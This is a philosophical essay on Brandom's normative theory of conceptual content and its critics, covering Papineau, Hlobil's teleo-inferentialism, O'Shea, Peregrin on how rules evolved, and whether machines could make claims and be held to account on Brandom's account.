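Biological theorists can still ask for another kind of explanation. Anyone who rides a bicycle has, in practice, the skill that the word "balance" describes. It would be silly to tell her that the notion is unintelligible, but we can still reasonably ask how people stay upright. Similarly, deVries asks how entitlements are related to causes, without claiming that "entitled" is meaningless. The argument about "green" does not explain this. Brandom partly agrees with him. People began using concepts at some point, and Brandom does not want that change to look like magic. He writes that explaining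 it in terms that already applied beforehand is "the very best way" to remove the mystery, where such an explanation is possible, but he denies that it is the only way.

The argument is also weaker for norms than for possibility, because of step 4. A critic may hold that understanding "green" requires only a disposition to apply it to green things and to draw certain conclusions. A speaker with only that disposition would not distinguish correct from incorrect uses. Brandom thinks dispositions are not enough because they include dispositions to err. But the possibility of error shows that the word has a standard of truth, and Papineau thinks there can be truth without an "ought". So Brandom's defence of unexplained norms depends on whether content involves norms.

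### Neither physics nor magic

Brandom refuses to reduce norms, but this does not commit him to anything supernatural, because he regards commitments and entitlements as at most a subject for the social sciences. Mortgages can't be defined in the language of chemistry either, and nobody concludes from this that they are supernatural.

The comparison with mortgages is only partly reassuring. Mortgages exist because people have certain beliefs and intentions about repayment, so a naturalist who can explain those states has little left to explain. Papineau says the same about social rules in general, which he takes to be facts about what the members of a society approve of and will put pressure on one another to do. Brandom cannot explain his norms this way, because the beliefs and intentions are supposed to get their content from the norms, so showing that the norms are social doesn't yet show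 that they fit into nature.

Brandom has sometimes tried another solution, which comes from the philosopher Huw Price. Price distinguishes object naturalists, who ask where in nature we can find the things our words refer to, from subject naturalists, who start with speakers as natural creatures and ask what they do with words. Perhaps the function of the phrase "conceptual norm" is not to refer to anything, and a description of social practice can fully explain its use. If so, nobody needs to search nature for conceptual norms.

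Hlobil doubts that Brandom is entitled to this answer, because Brandom also wants to explain how words come to be about things. Once he has done so, the phrase "conceptual norm" is presumably about something too, and we can ask where that thing is. Brandom might reply that the phrase refers to conceptual norms and that there is no more informative way to pick them out. This reply would be consistent, but the original critics would learn nothing from it. Hlobil does not press the point. He says only that many philosophers still consider it an open challenge to show that Brandom's theory is compatible with naturalism.

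### Animals, infants and the visual system

Papineau argues that theories which put norms first cannot allow that a cat crouching by a fence thinks there is a bird on the other side. Higher mammals and very young children often act in ways that lead us to attribute beliefs to them, yet they do not seem to observe any norms of judgement. His opponents must say either that they do observe norms, which is hard to believe, or that they have no beliefs. McDowell takes the second option, calling dumb animals natural beings "and no more". Papineau thinks this turns a real difference between animals and adult humans into a gulf between thought and mere mechanism. On his own view, norms come after belief. They guide creatures that have the notion of a true belief and want their beliefs to be true. Infants, and probably all animals, lack that notion.

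He adds human adults to the list, because psychologists have found that people regularly break elementary rules of logic and probability. He suggests that such poor reasoners still managed to send a man to the moon because people can choose better methods when it matters. This part of the objection does not work against Brandom, who requires only that people be answerable to norms, even if they fail to follow them. Tanney compares mistakes in reasoning to an error in baseball, which is a bad move but still a move in the game.

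Perceptual states are also awkward cases for Brandom's account. When you see a chair across the room, you represent a solid object some distance away and not the light it reflects, or you would not try to walk over and sit on it. Neander wanted a notion of content that would suit the scientific study of perception. On her theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a state of the visual system represents red if the system has the function of responding to red things by going into that state. Nobody asserts these states, asks for reasons for them or keeps score of them, so Brandom's account has nothing to offer a scientist who wants to explain how vision works. This seems the best reason a biological theorist could have for setting it aside.

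Brandom replies by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality. Practical intentionality is the cat's skilful directedness towards the bird, or a baby's towards a toy. Discursive intentionality is the aboutness of claims and judgements, and only this kind requires a practice of giving and asking for reasons. His wording does not always keep the two apart. In the 2001 paper he says he will use "intentionality", "representation", "concept-use" and "semantic content" interchangeably because the differences do not matter for his purposes there, although they matter a great deal to anyone who studies animals such as frogs.

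In the interview with Frápolli and Wischin, Frápolli asked whether discoveries about apes could blur the line between sapience and sentience. Brandom answered that his pragmatism usually inclines him to look for intermediate cases and his rationalism to make sharp distinctions, and that on this point he is a rationalist. Creatures on the far side of the line have to do several things:

- They treat one another as having normative statuses.
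- They distinguish being committed from being entitled to the commitment.
- They let one commitment bring others with it, and let it affect what else its holder is entitled to.
- They pass on commitments and entitlements by testimony.

Brandom allows some animals the first of these. He discussed the subject at length with Tomasello, who visited Pittsburgh for a year, and reports that Tomasello agreed that the beginnings of language seen among chimpanzees fall short of the rest. This is Brandom's own recollection, and it is not obvious what experiment could settle the matter. If an ape stopped heeding an unreliable caller, that would show that it kept track of reliability, but not that it thought the caller had lost a right.

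The sharp line can fit with gradual development. If people build bridges between islands one at a time, the work is gradual, but at a definite moment it first becomes possible to walk from any island to any other. A child's skills with reasons could likewise grow steadily and still reach Brandom's structure at a definite point. But a real three-year-old may ask for reasons about biscuits and not about the weather, and Brandom does not say how much of the structure has to be in place.

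Biological theorists also have to say where representation begins. Tyler Burge objects that their theories imply representation in plants and bacteria, where it explains nothing. Some biological theorists accept this implication. Schulte instead proposes that sensory representation begins with systems that keep track of an object's size, shape or colour while sensory stimulation changes. So a disputed boundary does not count against Brandom in particular.

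If Brandom uses his distinction to leave the cat to the biologists, he makes a real concession. The cat's state is then about a bird, and the cat is mistaken if a plastic bag is making the noise. The state's being about a bird does not depend on human interpreters, since cats hunted before there were any. So the cat has original intentionality, and Brandom's claim that only communities have it is false unless he restricts the claim to discursive intentionality. But a theory that explains how the cat's state is about a bird has not yet explained what it is to claim that there is a bird, to deny it, or to give it as a reason.

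Animals that seem to reason make the division harder to defend. Suppose a dog chasing a hare reaches a point where the path splits in three. It sniffs at two of the branches, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have ruled out two possibilities and drawn a conclusion. If so, a creature that does not hold others to commitments can already grasp incompatibility and make inferences, which are what Brandom uses to explain discursive content. Brandom would presumably say that the dog only behaves as if it had drawn a conclusion, and does not treat anything *as* a reason. He then needs a way to distinguish drawing a conclusion from merely seeming to, other than testing whether the creature can talk.

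### Does keeping score already take beliefs?

To challenge Ana, Ben has to hear what she says, remember that she said it, and want an answer. If these are already beliefs and desires with content, Brandom has used content to explain content. Brandom himself rules out orders and intentions as the source of the norms of thought for the same reason. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey makes a related point. Accounts of how people grasp or understand meanings typically presuppose intentional states, which biological theories try to explain.

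This charge is different from the complaint about unexplained norms. Brandom explains content by norms and norms by further norms, which may be unsatisfying, but he does not explain content by content. He could also avoid the charge if he only wanted to describe how contents and practices fit together, but Shapiro collects passages in which Brandom claims to explain what makes noises and marks mean what they mean.

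Papineau defends his own view by pointing out that not every circle is vicious. For example, people have the concept of arthritis partly because they belong to a community that uses the word by certain rules, but they could not follow those rules without being able to think about arthritis. He compares this to football, where there would be no matches without rules about who wins them, and those rules would make no sense without matches.

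It is hard to see how Brandom's practice could have begun if the first scorekeepers had no contentful states of any kind. A child who joins the practice has adults who can already treat her first words as claims and correct them, but the first scorekeepers had no such adults. Football does not face this problem, because its players can already run, kick and recognise a ball. Nor do Papineau's speakers, whose beliefs owe their content to something other than the rules of language.

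Brandom's answer draws on his view that knowing, believing or saying *that* something is so should be explained in terms of knowing *how* to do something. The people at the hut needed only to recognise an intruder and beat him, not to think that he lacked a right to enter. In the same way, the first scorekeepers could, through their actions, treat one another as committed before any of them could think about commitments.

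But the people at the hut still had to see the intruder, tell him from his neighbours and notice whether he held a leaf. These are cases of practical intentionality. Brandom can appeal to them without circularity as long as they do not get their content from the practice he is explaining. Something else must then explain that content, and a theory like Millikan's or Neander's is the obvious candidate. So he can answer the charge of circularity, but only by relying on the kind of content that biological theorists study.

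Hattiangadi's objection about sanctions remains even then, because a blow described simply as behaviour still fits many different norms. Practical intentionality rules out some of these norms, since an attacker responding to the missing leaf is not responding to the intruder's hat. It is much less clear whether it rules out enough to separate addition from quaddition.

### Could content do without norms?

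Papineau accepts that there are truths about how people ought to judge, but his central thesis is that they play no part in giving judgements their content. On his view, truth is a descriptive property, like the speed of a car. If you want your car to go fast, you ought to tune it well, and if you want a true belief, or if it matters morally that you have one, you ought to look at the evidence. In both cases the "ought" comes from the value people place on the result.

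If this is right, Brandom's argument goes wrong at its first step. He began with the idea that someone who judges a coin to be copper takes on a responsibility, and then looked for the source of that responsibility. Papineau can say that if the coin is brass, the judgement is false, and that nothing more needs explaining. A theory still has to explain why the thought concerns copper and not brass, but it can do so by citing functions, without finding anything that binds the thinker.

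Papineau applies this to his own side too. He thinks Millikan is wrong to speak of biological norms if she means anything prescriptive. Natural selection has arguably designed our knuckles for hitting people, but it does not follow that we ought to hit anyone. He thinks selection has also shaped our beliefs to track the truth, but this does not imply that they ought to.

Two of Papineau's examples are meant to show that nobody has a standing duty to seek the truth. An elderly man believes that his chance of getting cancer is low, and he avoids evidence that might disturb this belief because he knows that learning his real chance would upset him. A young man has heard that people with an inflated opinion of themselves are happier and more successful, so he looks for flattering evidence. Papineau cannot see that either man is doing anything wrong. True beliefs help people get what they want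 only when people act on them, and the elderly man can do nothing about cancer. Papineau adds that it doesn't seem to matter morally if musicologists are wrong about the drummer on Elvis's first Sun session.

These examples work better against a duty to seek evidence than against Brandom. His speakers are entitled to their claims by default and don't have to look for objections, but they must answer any that someone raises. If the old man's doctor shows him the figures, he cannot just say that he would rather not count them. Papineau concedes something close to this in a footnote. Both of his characters control which evidence they encounter. He doubts whether people can refuse to fit their beliefs to evidence they already have, and calls it an intriguing question why not. Brandom's answer is that believing something commits a person to its being true.

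Tanney argues that Papineau is wrong to trace the norm of truth to a desire for truth. Such a desire might explain why a woman stops visiting her astrologer, but only if she has come to believe that horoscopes are unreliable. That belief already aims at truth. If a further desire for truth were needed to make it do so, we would need another belief and another desire, and so on. In her view, it is part of the concept of belief that beliefs aim at the truth, whatever the believer wants. Papineau could accept that truth is the standard of success for beliefs and still ask why this should be an "ought". Tanney doesn't support Brandom's larger project either, since she agrees with Papineau that nobody will find non-circular conditions for having a contentful state by listing the norms that govern thought.

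Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss offer another argument against the norms. As *Norms of Intentionality* reports it, the norms that belong to content would have to guide what people do. To follow such a norm intentionally, a person must already have intentional states with content. Those states would have norms of their own, which the person would also have to follow, and this leads to a regress. Brandom used a similar regress to show that not all norms can be explicit rules. His norms start out implicit in what people do, so no one has to consult them first. But he then has to say how such a norm differs from a habit, which was the disputed point in his own argument.

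*Norms of Intentionality* responds that norms of content need not guide anyone. Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory and gets parts of it wrong. José, a city planner, draws up a plan for the same city. By coincidence, he proposes to change exactly the parts Joe misremembered, and to make them as Joe drew them, so the two sheets match molecule for molecule. Joe's map is wrong about those parts and José's plan is not, because a map ought to match the city, while the city ought to match the plan. Since the sheets are identical, the difference must lie in what each is for. Yet neither sheet is guided by a norm. The example also suggests an answer to Hattiangadi, who objects to norms of content because people can only be obliged to do what they are able to do. A norm of content applies to the map even though a map has no abilities.

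The example gives good reason to think that content involves norms of some sort. It gives less support to Brandom's account, because the map's norms come from what it is for, as Millikan's norms do, and a map can be wrong without anyone holding it responsible. Papineau would probably say that "ought to match" means no more here than "is accurate only if it matches".

On speech, however, Papineau comes close to Brandom. He accepts that an utterance would not be an assertion without a rule that people should say only what they know to be true. The rule need not be a good one, as long as speakers accept it, as they accept rules about splitting infinitives or which side of the road to drive on. But he denies that this social norm gives an asserted sentence its truth conditions, or that beliefs which do not depend on language need any such rule.

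### Which reasons count against the account itself?

Only the case against norms of content would refute Brandom outright, because his theory starts from the claim that judging involves responsibility. But Papineau's main conclusion is conditional. He argues that if a biological theory can explain content, then norms of judgement need no separate source. His argument therefore depends on how well that theory explains the judgements in question, and such theories have so far explained the mental states of frogs better than human judgements about things like democracy.

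The objection about animals refutes the claim that all original intentionality belongs to communities, but it does not affect Brandom's account of claims and reasons. People who study vision have good reason to set *Making It Explicit* aside, because it addresses a different subject. The charge of circularity would succeed against a version of the theory that allowed no content outside discursive practice, but Brandom does not have to defend that version.

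The complaint that Brandom's norms lack a natural explanation is harder to classify. It does not show that he is wrong about what gives claims their content, because norms may be real even if nobody has explained them. But it is still relevant to his account, because he wants us to be able to understand how concept use arose. An explanation of his inferential norms in terms that already applied to creatures without concepts would answer the complaint, and nothing in his 2001 argument rules out such an explanation.

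## Can norms of reasoning be given a biological basis?

Biological theories of content work best where getting things right made a difference to survival, as with the frog's signal for food. It is hard to explain the concept of democracy this way, and harder still to explain the concept of complex numbers, which presumably have no effects on anyone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander and Schulte call this the "weightiest objection" to biological theories. The objection also matters for Brandom, because a biological explanation of his norms would have to cover words like "democracy".

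### The trouble with "democracy"

Some things cannot have affected our ancestors' fitness because they lie in the future or do not exist. Others, such as quarks, affected it but are everywhere, so our ancestors could not have gained an advantage by distinguishing their presence from their absence. Hlobil describes the difficulty in terms of truth. If a belief has to be true to serve its function, its success should depend on the facts that make it true. But a shared belief in a god might hold a community together whether or not the god exists.

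In her 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, Neander tried to solve only the part of the problem of intentionality she considered within reach. According to the review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, this part is the content of perceptual states that do not involve concepts. Hlobil quotes her concession that "we might be unable to explain sophisticated forms of intentionality at present", because their ties to the rest of nature may be too complicated.

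Neander and Schulte point out that no other naturalistic theory has made such concepts perfectly clear either. Some biological theorists hope to define them in terms of simpler ones, as we might define *bachelor* in terms of *male*, *adult* and *not married*. Hlobil doubts that this will work, because philosophers have tried for a century to define even *knowledge* this way without success. Complex concepts might depend on simpler ones without being definable by them, but someone would still need to explain how.

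Millikan relies on what she calls derived functions. An octopus has mechanisms that were naturally selected for producing camouflage. When they produce a pattern that no octopus has worn before, the pattern still has the function of hiding this octopus against this background. In the same way, a learning mechanism can give a new concept a function that no ancestor's concept had. This works well for recognising a new acquaintance, since we may have a mechanism selected for recognising faces. It is less clear which earlier successes would set the standard for the concept *democracy*.

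Brandom does not have this problem, because "democracy" clearly has a role in reasoning. For example, if a country is a democracy, we can infer that it regularly holds elections. Hlobil therefore tries to keep Brandom's account of content and replace his account of where the norms come from.

### Hlobil's teleo-inferentialism

In steps, the theory runs as follows:

1. The norms for inferring with a word determine its content.
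2. A capacity brings with it a standard for judging how well someone or something exercises it.
3. Inferring is a capacity, and it includes more particular ones, such as the capacity to reason with "democracy".
4. People acquire these particular capacities by exercising an innate capacity to learn them.
5. The standard for a word is the one belonging to the capacity that this learning would produce if nothing went wrong with it, given the learning opportunities the person had.

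The second step uses "capacity" in a demanding sense, for something that can be exercised well or badly. The ability to ride a bicycle is a capacity in this sense, but a bucket's capacity to hold ten litres is not, because holding them takes no skill. An immune system's capacity to protect its owner also qualifies, although the system has no intentions and nobody set it a goal. Hlobil assumes, as teleosemanticists do, that functions of this kind are a legitimate part of nature. If inferring is a capacity in the same sense, the standards for good inference need not come from anybody's assessment.

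These standards must differ from word to word, and the words are not innate. Hlobil explains this by comparing inference with manners. Suppose humans have an innate capacity to learn social norms, whose function is to let us live together in a coordinated way. A child who grows up in a house where people take off their shoes acquires a particular capacity whose function is to follow that rule. The household set the rule, but the child could learn it only because of an innate capacity that has its own standard of working properly.

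Hlobil reads Millikan as holding that a learned ability inherits the function of the mechanism that produced it, but he thinks the two functions differ. The capacity to learn has the function of producing sound capacities to infer, while a capacity to reason with "democracy" has the function of producing good inferences with that word. This is how a word can have norms that none of our ancestors followed.

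Hlobil keeps much of Brandom's account. Content is still a role in reasoning, and which role a child learns depends on how the people around her reason. But Hlobil gives up the claim that people create the norms of reasoning by holding one another to them.

### What makes "+" mean addition?

Hlobil tests the theory on Kripke's sceptic, who asks what makes it true that you meant addition by "+" and not quaddition, a function that matches addition except that it gives 5 when either number is 57 or more. On this theory, your schooling and human nature together made this true. A human being whose learning capacity worked properly would learn to add from ordinary arithmetic lessons. To teach quaddition, a teacher would have to say that numbers above 56 need special treatment, because pupils do not assume this.

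Suppose that a pupil gets the ordinary lessons and ends up disposed to answer 5 for all the larger sums. On Hlobil's view, she has a defective capacity for addition. A Martian who gets the same lessons and acquires the same disposition, but whose learning has worked as a Martian's should, has a good capacity for quaddition. The two may even be physically alike in this respect, but their capacities differ because one is a human and the other is a Martian.

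This lets Hlobil accept Kripke's objections to dispositions. People make mistakes in addition, but they also make mistakes in reading aloud, and nobody concludes that they have some other capacity. The capacity to read aloud also sets a standard for books too long for anyone to finish, so a finite creature can be subject to a standard that covers infinitely many cases. And a person's capacity guides her when she adds, much as the capacity to raise an arm guides her when she raises it, so she does not need to consult a rule first.

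The theory also explains how someone can have a concept that she only partly understands. Mark Greenberg objected that two people might be disposed to make the same inferences even though one fully understands one concept and the other partly understands a different one. On a theory that relies on dispositions, they must have the same concept. Hlobil can distinguish them by what each would have learned if all had gone well.

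Hlobil accepts an odd consequence of his view. In an imagined case, Abby grows up on a desert island, where her parents teach her British spelling. Her learning goes wrong, and by a fluke she spells every word as Americans do. Hlobil holds that when she is rescued and taken to America, she arrives as a bad British speller, not a good American one. After she has lived there for a while without anyone objecting to her spelling, she acquires the American capacity, perhaps without noticing, just as someone may set out to tune a guitar and find that it is already in tune.

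The verdict is consistent, and it is easier to accept than it first sounds, because Abby's spelling matched the American rules by accident. But her capacity changes in America because of how people there respond to her. Brandom could give nearly the same account, except that he thinks these responses make some spellings correct, while Hlobil treats them as opportunities for learning.

The sceptic can ask how we know that sound human learning leads to addition. Hlobil answers that we might be wrong about this, but that there is still a fact of the matter, which the sceptic denied. A more serious objection is that no purely natural description of human learners shows that a pupil who ends up with quaddition has learned *badly*. Hlobil concedes that this may be true if the description has to avoid evaluative words. But he assumes that he may use such words freely, and he is open to the view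 that nature contains more than the natural sciences recognise.

This is a large concession, because critics objected to the unexplained norms in Brandom's account. Hlobil's advantage was supposed to be that his norms are the same kind as those for hearts.

A theorist who tied the norms to selection could add that past learners benefited from the way their minds extended a few examples to new cases. The sceptic will object that those learners too met only finitely many cases, so their history also fits a mechanism that makes an exception later on. But a built-in exception would presumably need an additional part, and selection cannot have favoured that part for its effects if it never had any. This reply is promising, but it depends on the view that functions come from history, on which Hlobil stays neutral.

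### What is inference for?

Hlobil also declines to say what the function of inference is, but he mentions several proposals that his account could adopt. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that reasoning evolved to help people succeed in arguments with one another. Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way think that its function is to take us from fitting attitudes to further fitting attitudes. Many others connect its function with knowledge or true belief.

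Which function we assign to inference affects what words mean. Hlobil gives "We live in a democracy, so we live in a society without domination" as an example of a bad inference. If the function of inference is to reach true beliefs, this inference is bad because some democracies contain domination. If the function is to succeed in arguments, and this inference regularly persuades people, it is less obvious why the inference should be bad. Since good inferences determine content, different functions could give "democracy" different contents.

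The theory also needs the function of inference to explain how a whole community can reason badly. A good student of chemistry in Lavoisier's time would have learned to infer that any acid contains oxygen. Hlobil's fifth step seems to make this inference good, which would mean that chemists who later gave it up changed the meaning of "acid" rather than correcting a mistake. Hlobil could exclude the inference from those that determine meaning, since he leaves open which ones do. Or he could say that it failed to do what inferences are for, because it led to false beliefs about hydrochloric acid, but this second answer uses the notion of truth.

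Hlobil recognizes that if we can say what inference is for only by mentioning truth or reference, then sentences must have truth conditions before they have inferential roles. This is a problem for inferentialists, who want to explain truth conditions in terms of inferential roles. He thinks it is a merit of his theory that it makes clear what a pure inferentialist still has to provide. He also offers a less pure version, in which ordinary teleosemantics explains the content of simple states and inferential norms explain the content of sophisticated concepts.

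The less pure version seems more promising. Engineers reason with complex numbers to predict electric currents, and they can check the predictions with a meter. Perhaps the function of such reasoning is to lead from true simple beliefs to other true simple beliefs. This would help biology explain a concept whose objects have no effects. It would probably not be enough to determine the concept, though, because different rules for reasoning about numbers could lead to the same meter readings. Accepting this version would also mean giving up Brandom's ambition to explain all representation in terms of inference.

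Hlobil expects critics to object that he has assumed a function for inference without justifying the assumption. He replies that every naturalist must think the norms of good inference have some natural explanation, since the only alternative is to deny that such norms exist, and philosophers can hardly do that when their work depends on argument. This gives naturalists a reason to expect an explanation, but it could be social rather than biological.

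Catarina Dutilh Novaes has suggested that reasoning may not be a product of biological evolution. Hlobil answers that his theory requires only that people can learn to reason well or badly and that this standard is natural, so reasoning need not be an adaptation. We already call some people slow learners, and learning to reason seems to be an essential part of a good human life.

This answer weakens the link with biology. People who call a child a slow learner are assessing her, and Brandom's account began with assessment. It is also far from obvious that "a good human life" describes something in nature, as "a heart that pumps blood" does. Hlobil says naturalists will want an account of a good human life but does not give one. He also leaves open whether his theory can explain how thoughts represent things.

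### O'Shea on Sellars's two kinds of norm

O'Shea does not try to derive the norms for concepts from biological functions. He divides the labour between Millikan and Brandom, following a plan he finds in Sellars. In "Mental Events" (1981), Sellars described animals as makers of maps. A bee has states that locate it in its surroundings and guide what it does next. Humans have such states too, and natural selection can produce them without language.

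O'Shea thinks language adds another natural map. A community trains its children to say "red" when they see red things, because this is how they ought to speak, and so the word comes to be reliably connected with red things. The connection is an ordinary causal one that a scientist could study, but it exists only because people enforce the norm. Brandom's norms would then help to explain a relation between words and things that naturalists usually try to explain without norms.

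Brandom raised doubts about this plan in a 2009 seminar on Sellars. Sellars had called it a truism that putting "red" together with a name tells us that the thing named is red. Brandom pointed out that this is not true, since someone can put the words together without asserting anything, for example after "if". O'Shea agrees, but thinks the objection does not count against Sellars, who was describing the causal pattern that results once people make assertions, not explaining what makes an utterance an assertion. Brandom's own theory of assertion can supply that explanation.

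This seems right, and it means that Brandom could accept that animals represent things without changing his account of claims. O'Shea keeps Brandom's view that norms can't be translated into descriptions of behaviour, and gives up only Brandom's reluctance to discuss representation below the level of concepts. But the norms for concepts still need a natural explanation.

O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, attributes to Sellars the view that norms of reasoning are conceptually irreducible but causally reducible. An example from Millikan helps explain the difference. If you tell an English speaker that the German word "rot" means red, you are getting her to use "rot" as she already uses "red". A scientist could describe how Germans learn the word and what they do with it without using "means". This description would not serve the same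 purpose as the original remark, but it might explain everything that happens when Germans use the word.

Brandom may not object to this. O'Shea notes that Brandom, when he speaks of "norms all the way down", says only that we *can* interpret a community in this way, and that elsewhere he allows for a natural account of how people acquired the necessary abilities. The project is hard to carry out, however. Sellars hoped to explain the force of an "ought" by the intentions of a community, which its members could express by saying "we shall". But if these intentions already have content, they cannot help explain how content began. O'Shea leaves open whether the project can succeed.

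### How could rules have evolved?

O'Shea credits the Czech philosopher Jaroslav Peregrin with taking up the question of origins. Peregrin (2014), in *Inferentialism*, begins with a reason to think that rules should not have evolved at all. Following a rule often means doing something that benefits others at one's own expense. Suppose that two hunters come upon a dead animal with six units of meat. If both fight, each gets three units on average and uses up two in fighting. If only one fights, he takes all six, but loses about one in storing what he cannot eat. If neither fights, they share. The table gives what a hunter gains:

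| | The other hunter fights | The other hunter does not fight |
|---|---|---|
| He fights | 1 | 5 |
| He does not fight | 0 | 3 |

A hunter does better by fighting, whatever the other hunter does. Yet two hunters who fight get one unit each, while two who share get three each. Biologists have proposed several solutions. Hunters who meet repeatedly can share only with those who share in return. They can also punish those who refuse to share, and perhaps those who refuse to punish, or they can avoid bad partners.

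Peregrin thinks a rule combines these measures. He draws on Sellars's distinction between what someone ought to do and what ought to be the case. A small child cannot obey the instruction "say 'red' only of red things", because she does not understand it. But it can still be true that she ought to be in the habit of doing so, and her parents can act on this by correcting her. When the training succeeds, she acquires the habit and comes to regard it as proper, and later she corrects her own children. The pattern can then pass from one generation to the next without genes for it.

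Peregrin sketches how rules of inference might have started in this way. Members of a group tend to make a certain sound when there is danger. The sound is useful, so they begin to discourage one another from making it when there is no danger. Another sound might go with safety. Someone can make both sounds at once, but the others treat this as wrong, and so the two sounds become incompatible in something like Brandom's sense. If there is also a sound for tigers, then whenever it is proper to make that sound, it is also proper to make the sound for danger. This is a first step towards inferring the second from the first.

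Peregrin also has an answer to the problem about "democracy". Wittgenstein observed that the purpose of cooking explains its rules, whereas the rules of chess are arbitrary, since someone who follows different rules is playing a different game. Peregrin thinks that the rules of a language are arbitrary like those of chess, but that language as a whole still has an evolutionary purpose, which English and Turkish serve equally well with different rules. If so, selection does not have to explain the norms for each word, and nobody needs to find an advantage that our ancestors gained from the word "democracy".

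Peregrin tries to reconcile Brandom with Millikan and with the American philosopher Daniel Dennett in the same way. Dennett remarked that errors are a kind of stupidity on a biological view and a kind of naughtiness on Brandom's. Peregrin replies that misusing a word breaks a social rule, but that it would be stupid for a community not to enforce such rules. His proposal explains why we have languages, but he still needs the corrections and assessments that Brandom describes to explain what any particular word means.

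Peregrin is willing to give up Brandom's resistance to naturalism. In *Inferentialism on Naturalized Grounds* (2022), he argues that Brandom's theory contains the materials for a naturalistic theory of meaning, even though Brandom says that norms cannot be reduced to anything natural. Researchers at the University of Hradec Králové, with which both Peregrin and Hlobil have been affiliated, also hold that inferentialism can drop Brandom's anti-naturalism "without loss".

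Whether anything is lost depends on what happens when people first treat a sound as improper. If they merely tend to hiss at whoever makes it, Hattiangadi's objection applies, because their hissing fits many different rules. Peregrin goes further and conjectures that people trained in a pattern come to represent it as desirable. But representing something as desirable is already a state with content. *Rules*, a critical review of an earlier book of his in Czech, raises a related objection, that his conception of a rule as knowledge that something ought to be so does not suit his evolutionary approach.

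Peregrin could borrow Brandom's answer about the first scorekeepers and say that the first people to correct one another needed only practical intentionality. Biological functions would then explain how the practice of correction began, and social norms would explain the content of what people later said. He would still have to show how hissing at the wrong sound developed into holding a speaker responsible for a claim.

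## What would a machine have to do to have contentful states on Brandom's account?

Brandom does not think a reasoner has to be an organism, even if evolution explains how people came to reason. When Frápolli and Wischin interviewed him in July 2018, Frápolli asked whether artificial neural networks could deal with conceptual content. Brandom answered that he saw no reason in principle why computers could not be discursive creatures, which make claims and give reasons for them. He added that the problem is not that they are machines with on/off switches.

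The philosopher John Searle opposes this view. As Brandom understands him, Searle thinks artificial intelligence without sentience makes no sense, because nothing can think unless it is conscious. Brandom rejects this because he distinguishes sapience sharply from sentience. The parrot that says "That's red!" is presumably conscious, but its consciousness does not make its utterance a claim.

The parrot example shows only that sentience is not enough for sapience. Searle could agree and still hold that sapience requires sentience. Brandom's case against Searle has to rest on his positive account, which does not require a creature to feel anything in order to make a claim. In his 2026 address, Brandom credits Kant with the idea that rational beings differ from everything else in function, not in containing some special mental stuff. Someone who is sure that understanding must be conscious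 will probably reject the whole account.

### Joining a practice and starting one

Brandom thinks it important to separate two questions:

- Could a computer come to take part in our discursive practices?
- Could a group of computers, or of programs running on one computer, give content to the messages they exchange without any interaction with us?

A computer that joined our practices would use words that people had already made meaningful, as children do. A child who learns the word "copper" can have beliefs about copper without having helped to create the norms for using the word. Since Brandom thinks that any individual has beliefs only as a participant in a practice, a machine's beliefs would not be less genuine just because its words came from us.

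The question about a community of machines is harder because the machines would have to create the norms themselves. Suppose two warehouse robots exchange signals, and one signal regularly makes the receiving robot avoid an aisle. An engineer may read the signal as "this aisle is blocked", but so far its content comes from the engineer. For the robots to have original intentionality, they would have to hold each other to a standard of their own by which the signal could be wrong. A group of language models chatting in English would be a poor test of this, because people have already given the English words their meaning. Brandom calls the question about a community of machines "much more challenging", though he sees no reason in principle why the answer must be no.

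He thought joining our practices was easier partly because computers were already "second-class members of our discursive community". For example, he said, we use them to extend our senses and treat them as reporters. A camera that reads number plates can give the police a reason to believe that a car crossed a bridge, much as Ana's report can give Ben a reason to believe that something is red. But if the driver objects, an official, not the camera, has to show that the camera was working or withdraw the charge.

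Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that this limitation applies to machines generally. They think the reasons for doubting that we can hold machines responsible for what they do are also reasons for doubting that we can hold them to account for the truth of what they produce. They conclude that machine "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This describes the number-plate camera well. Whether it must be true of every machine depends on what accountability involves.

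### A checklist for machines

In his answer about apes, Brandom listed much of what a creature must do to count as making claims. The table applies those conditions to a machine and adds two from his wider theory, incompatibility and accountability.

| Condition | What a machine would have to do |
|---|---|
| Separate commitment from entitlement | Recognise that a speaker still stands by a claim after losing the right to it |
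| Follow consequences | Treat someone who calls a coin copper as also committed to its conducting electricity |
| Respect incompatibility | Stop relying on two of its own claims when it finds that they exclude each other, until it has decided which to give up |
| Accept and give testimony | Rely on what others tell it, refer objections back to them, and let others rely on its word in the same way |
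| Hold others to account | Ask for reasons when a claim conflicts with something it is entitled to, and stop relying on the claim if it gets none |
| Answer to others | Defend its claims or withdraw them, and lose authority if it does neither |

A program can get quite far down this list by keeping records. Brandom told Richard Marshall in an interview for the magazine 3:AM that scorekeeping is the basis for the artificial intelligence in one version of The Sims, a game about simulated people. He meant this as encouragement to AI researchers and did not suggest that the characters have beliefs. If the game updates a character's record wrongly, the update is wrong by the designers' standard, and the characters cannot object to it.

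Frápolli suggested that computers might recognise authority, for example when they let a programmer change the system because she has entered the right password. This is similar to the hut that people may enter only with a leaf. For Brandom, the neighbours at the hut differ from the login program because they take a visitor to be entitled or not, while the program merely lets people in or keeps them out. But if Hattiangadi is right, we cannot tell from the neighbours' behaviour alone which norm they are enforcing, or how they differ from the program. Whether a machine meets Brandom's conditions is therefore partly a matter of interpretation, even among people who agree about everything it does.

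People's attitudes also matter, because Brandom thinks normative statuses depend on them. If nobody ever held a machine to what it said, it would not be responsible for anything. But being treated as responsible is not enough. Scolding a printer does not make it owe anyone an explanation, because it can do nothing else on the list.

The ban from the festival in Brandom's example is a penalty that involves no pain. It suggests that people could hold a machine to account even if it feels nothing, because punishing it need not be pointless. For instance, they could stop accepting the machine's claims on a subject until it had justified its earlier ones. This would be a real sanction if the machine's standing affected what it could go on to do in the practice. A critic may reply that responsibility requires caring about one's standing, and Brandom's conditions do not settle whether something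 could care in the relevant way without feeling.

A machine without senses could also meet these conditions. In an essay on Sellars in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Bob Brandom's Recent Philosophy of Language* (Amoretti, Penco and Pitto, 2009), Brandom contrasts the parrot with a blind speaker, who can reason with the word "green" but cannot pick out green things by sight. Blind speakers understand the word, and can learn from others which things are green. A machine without a camera could do the same in our community.

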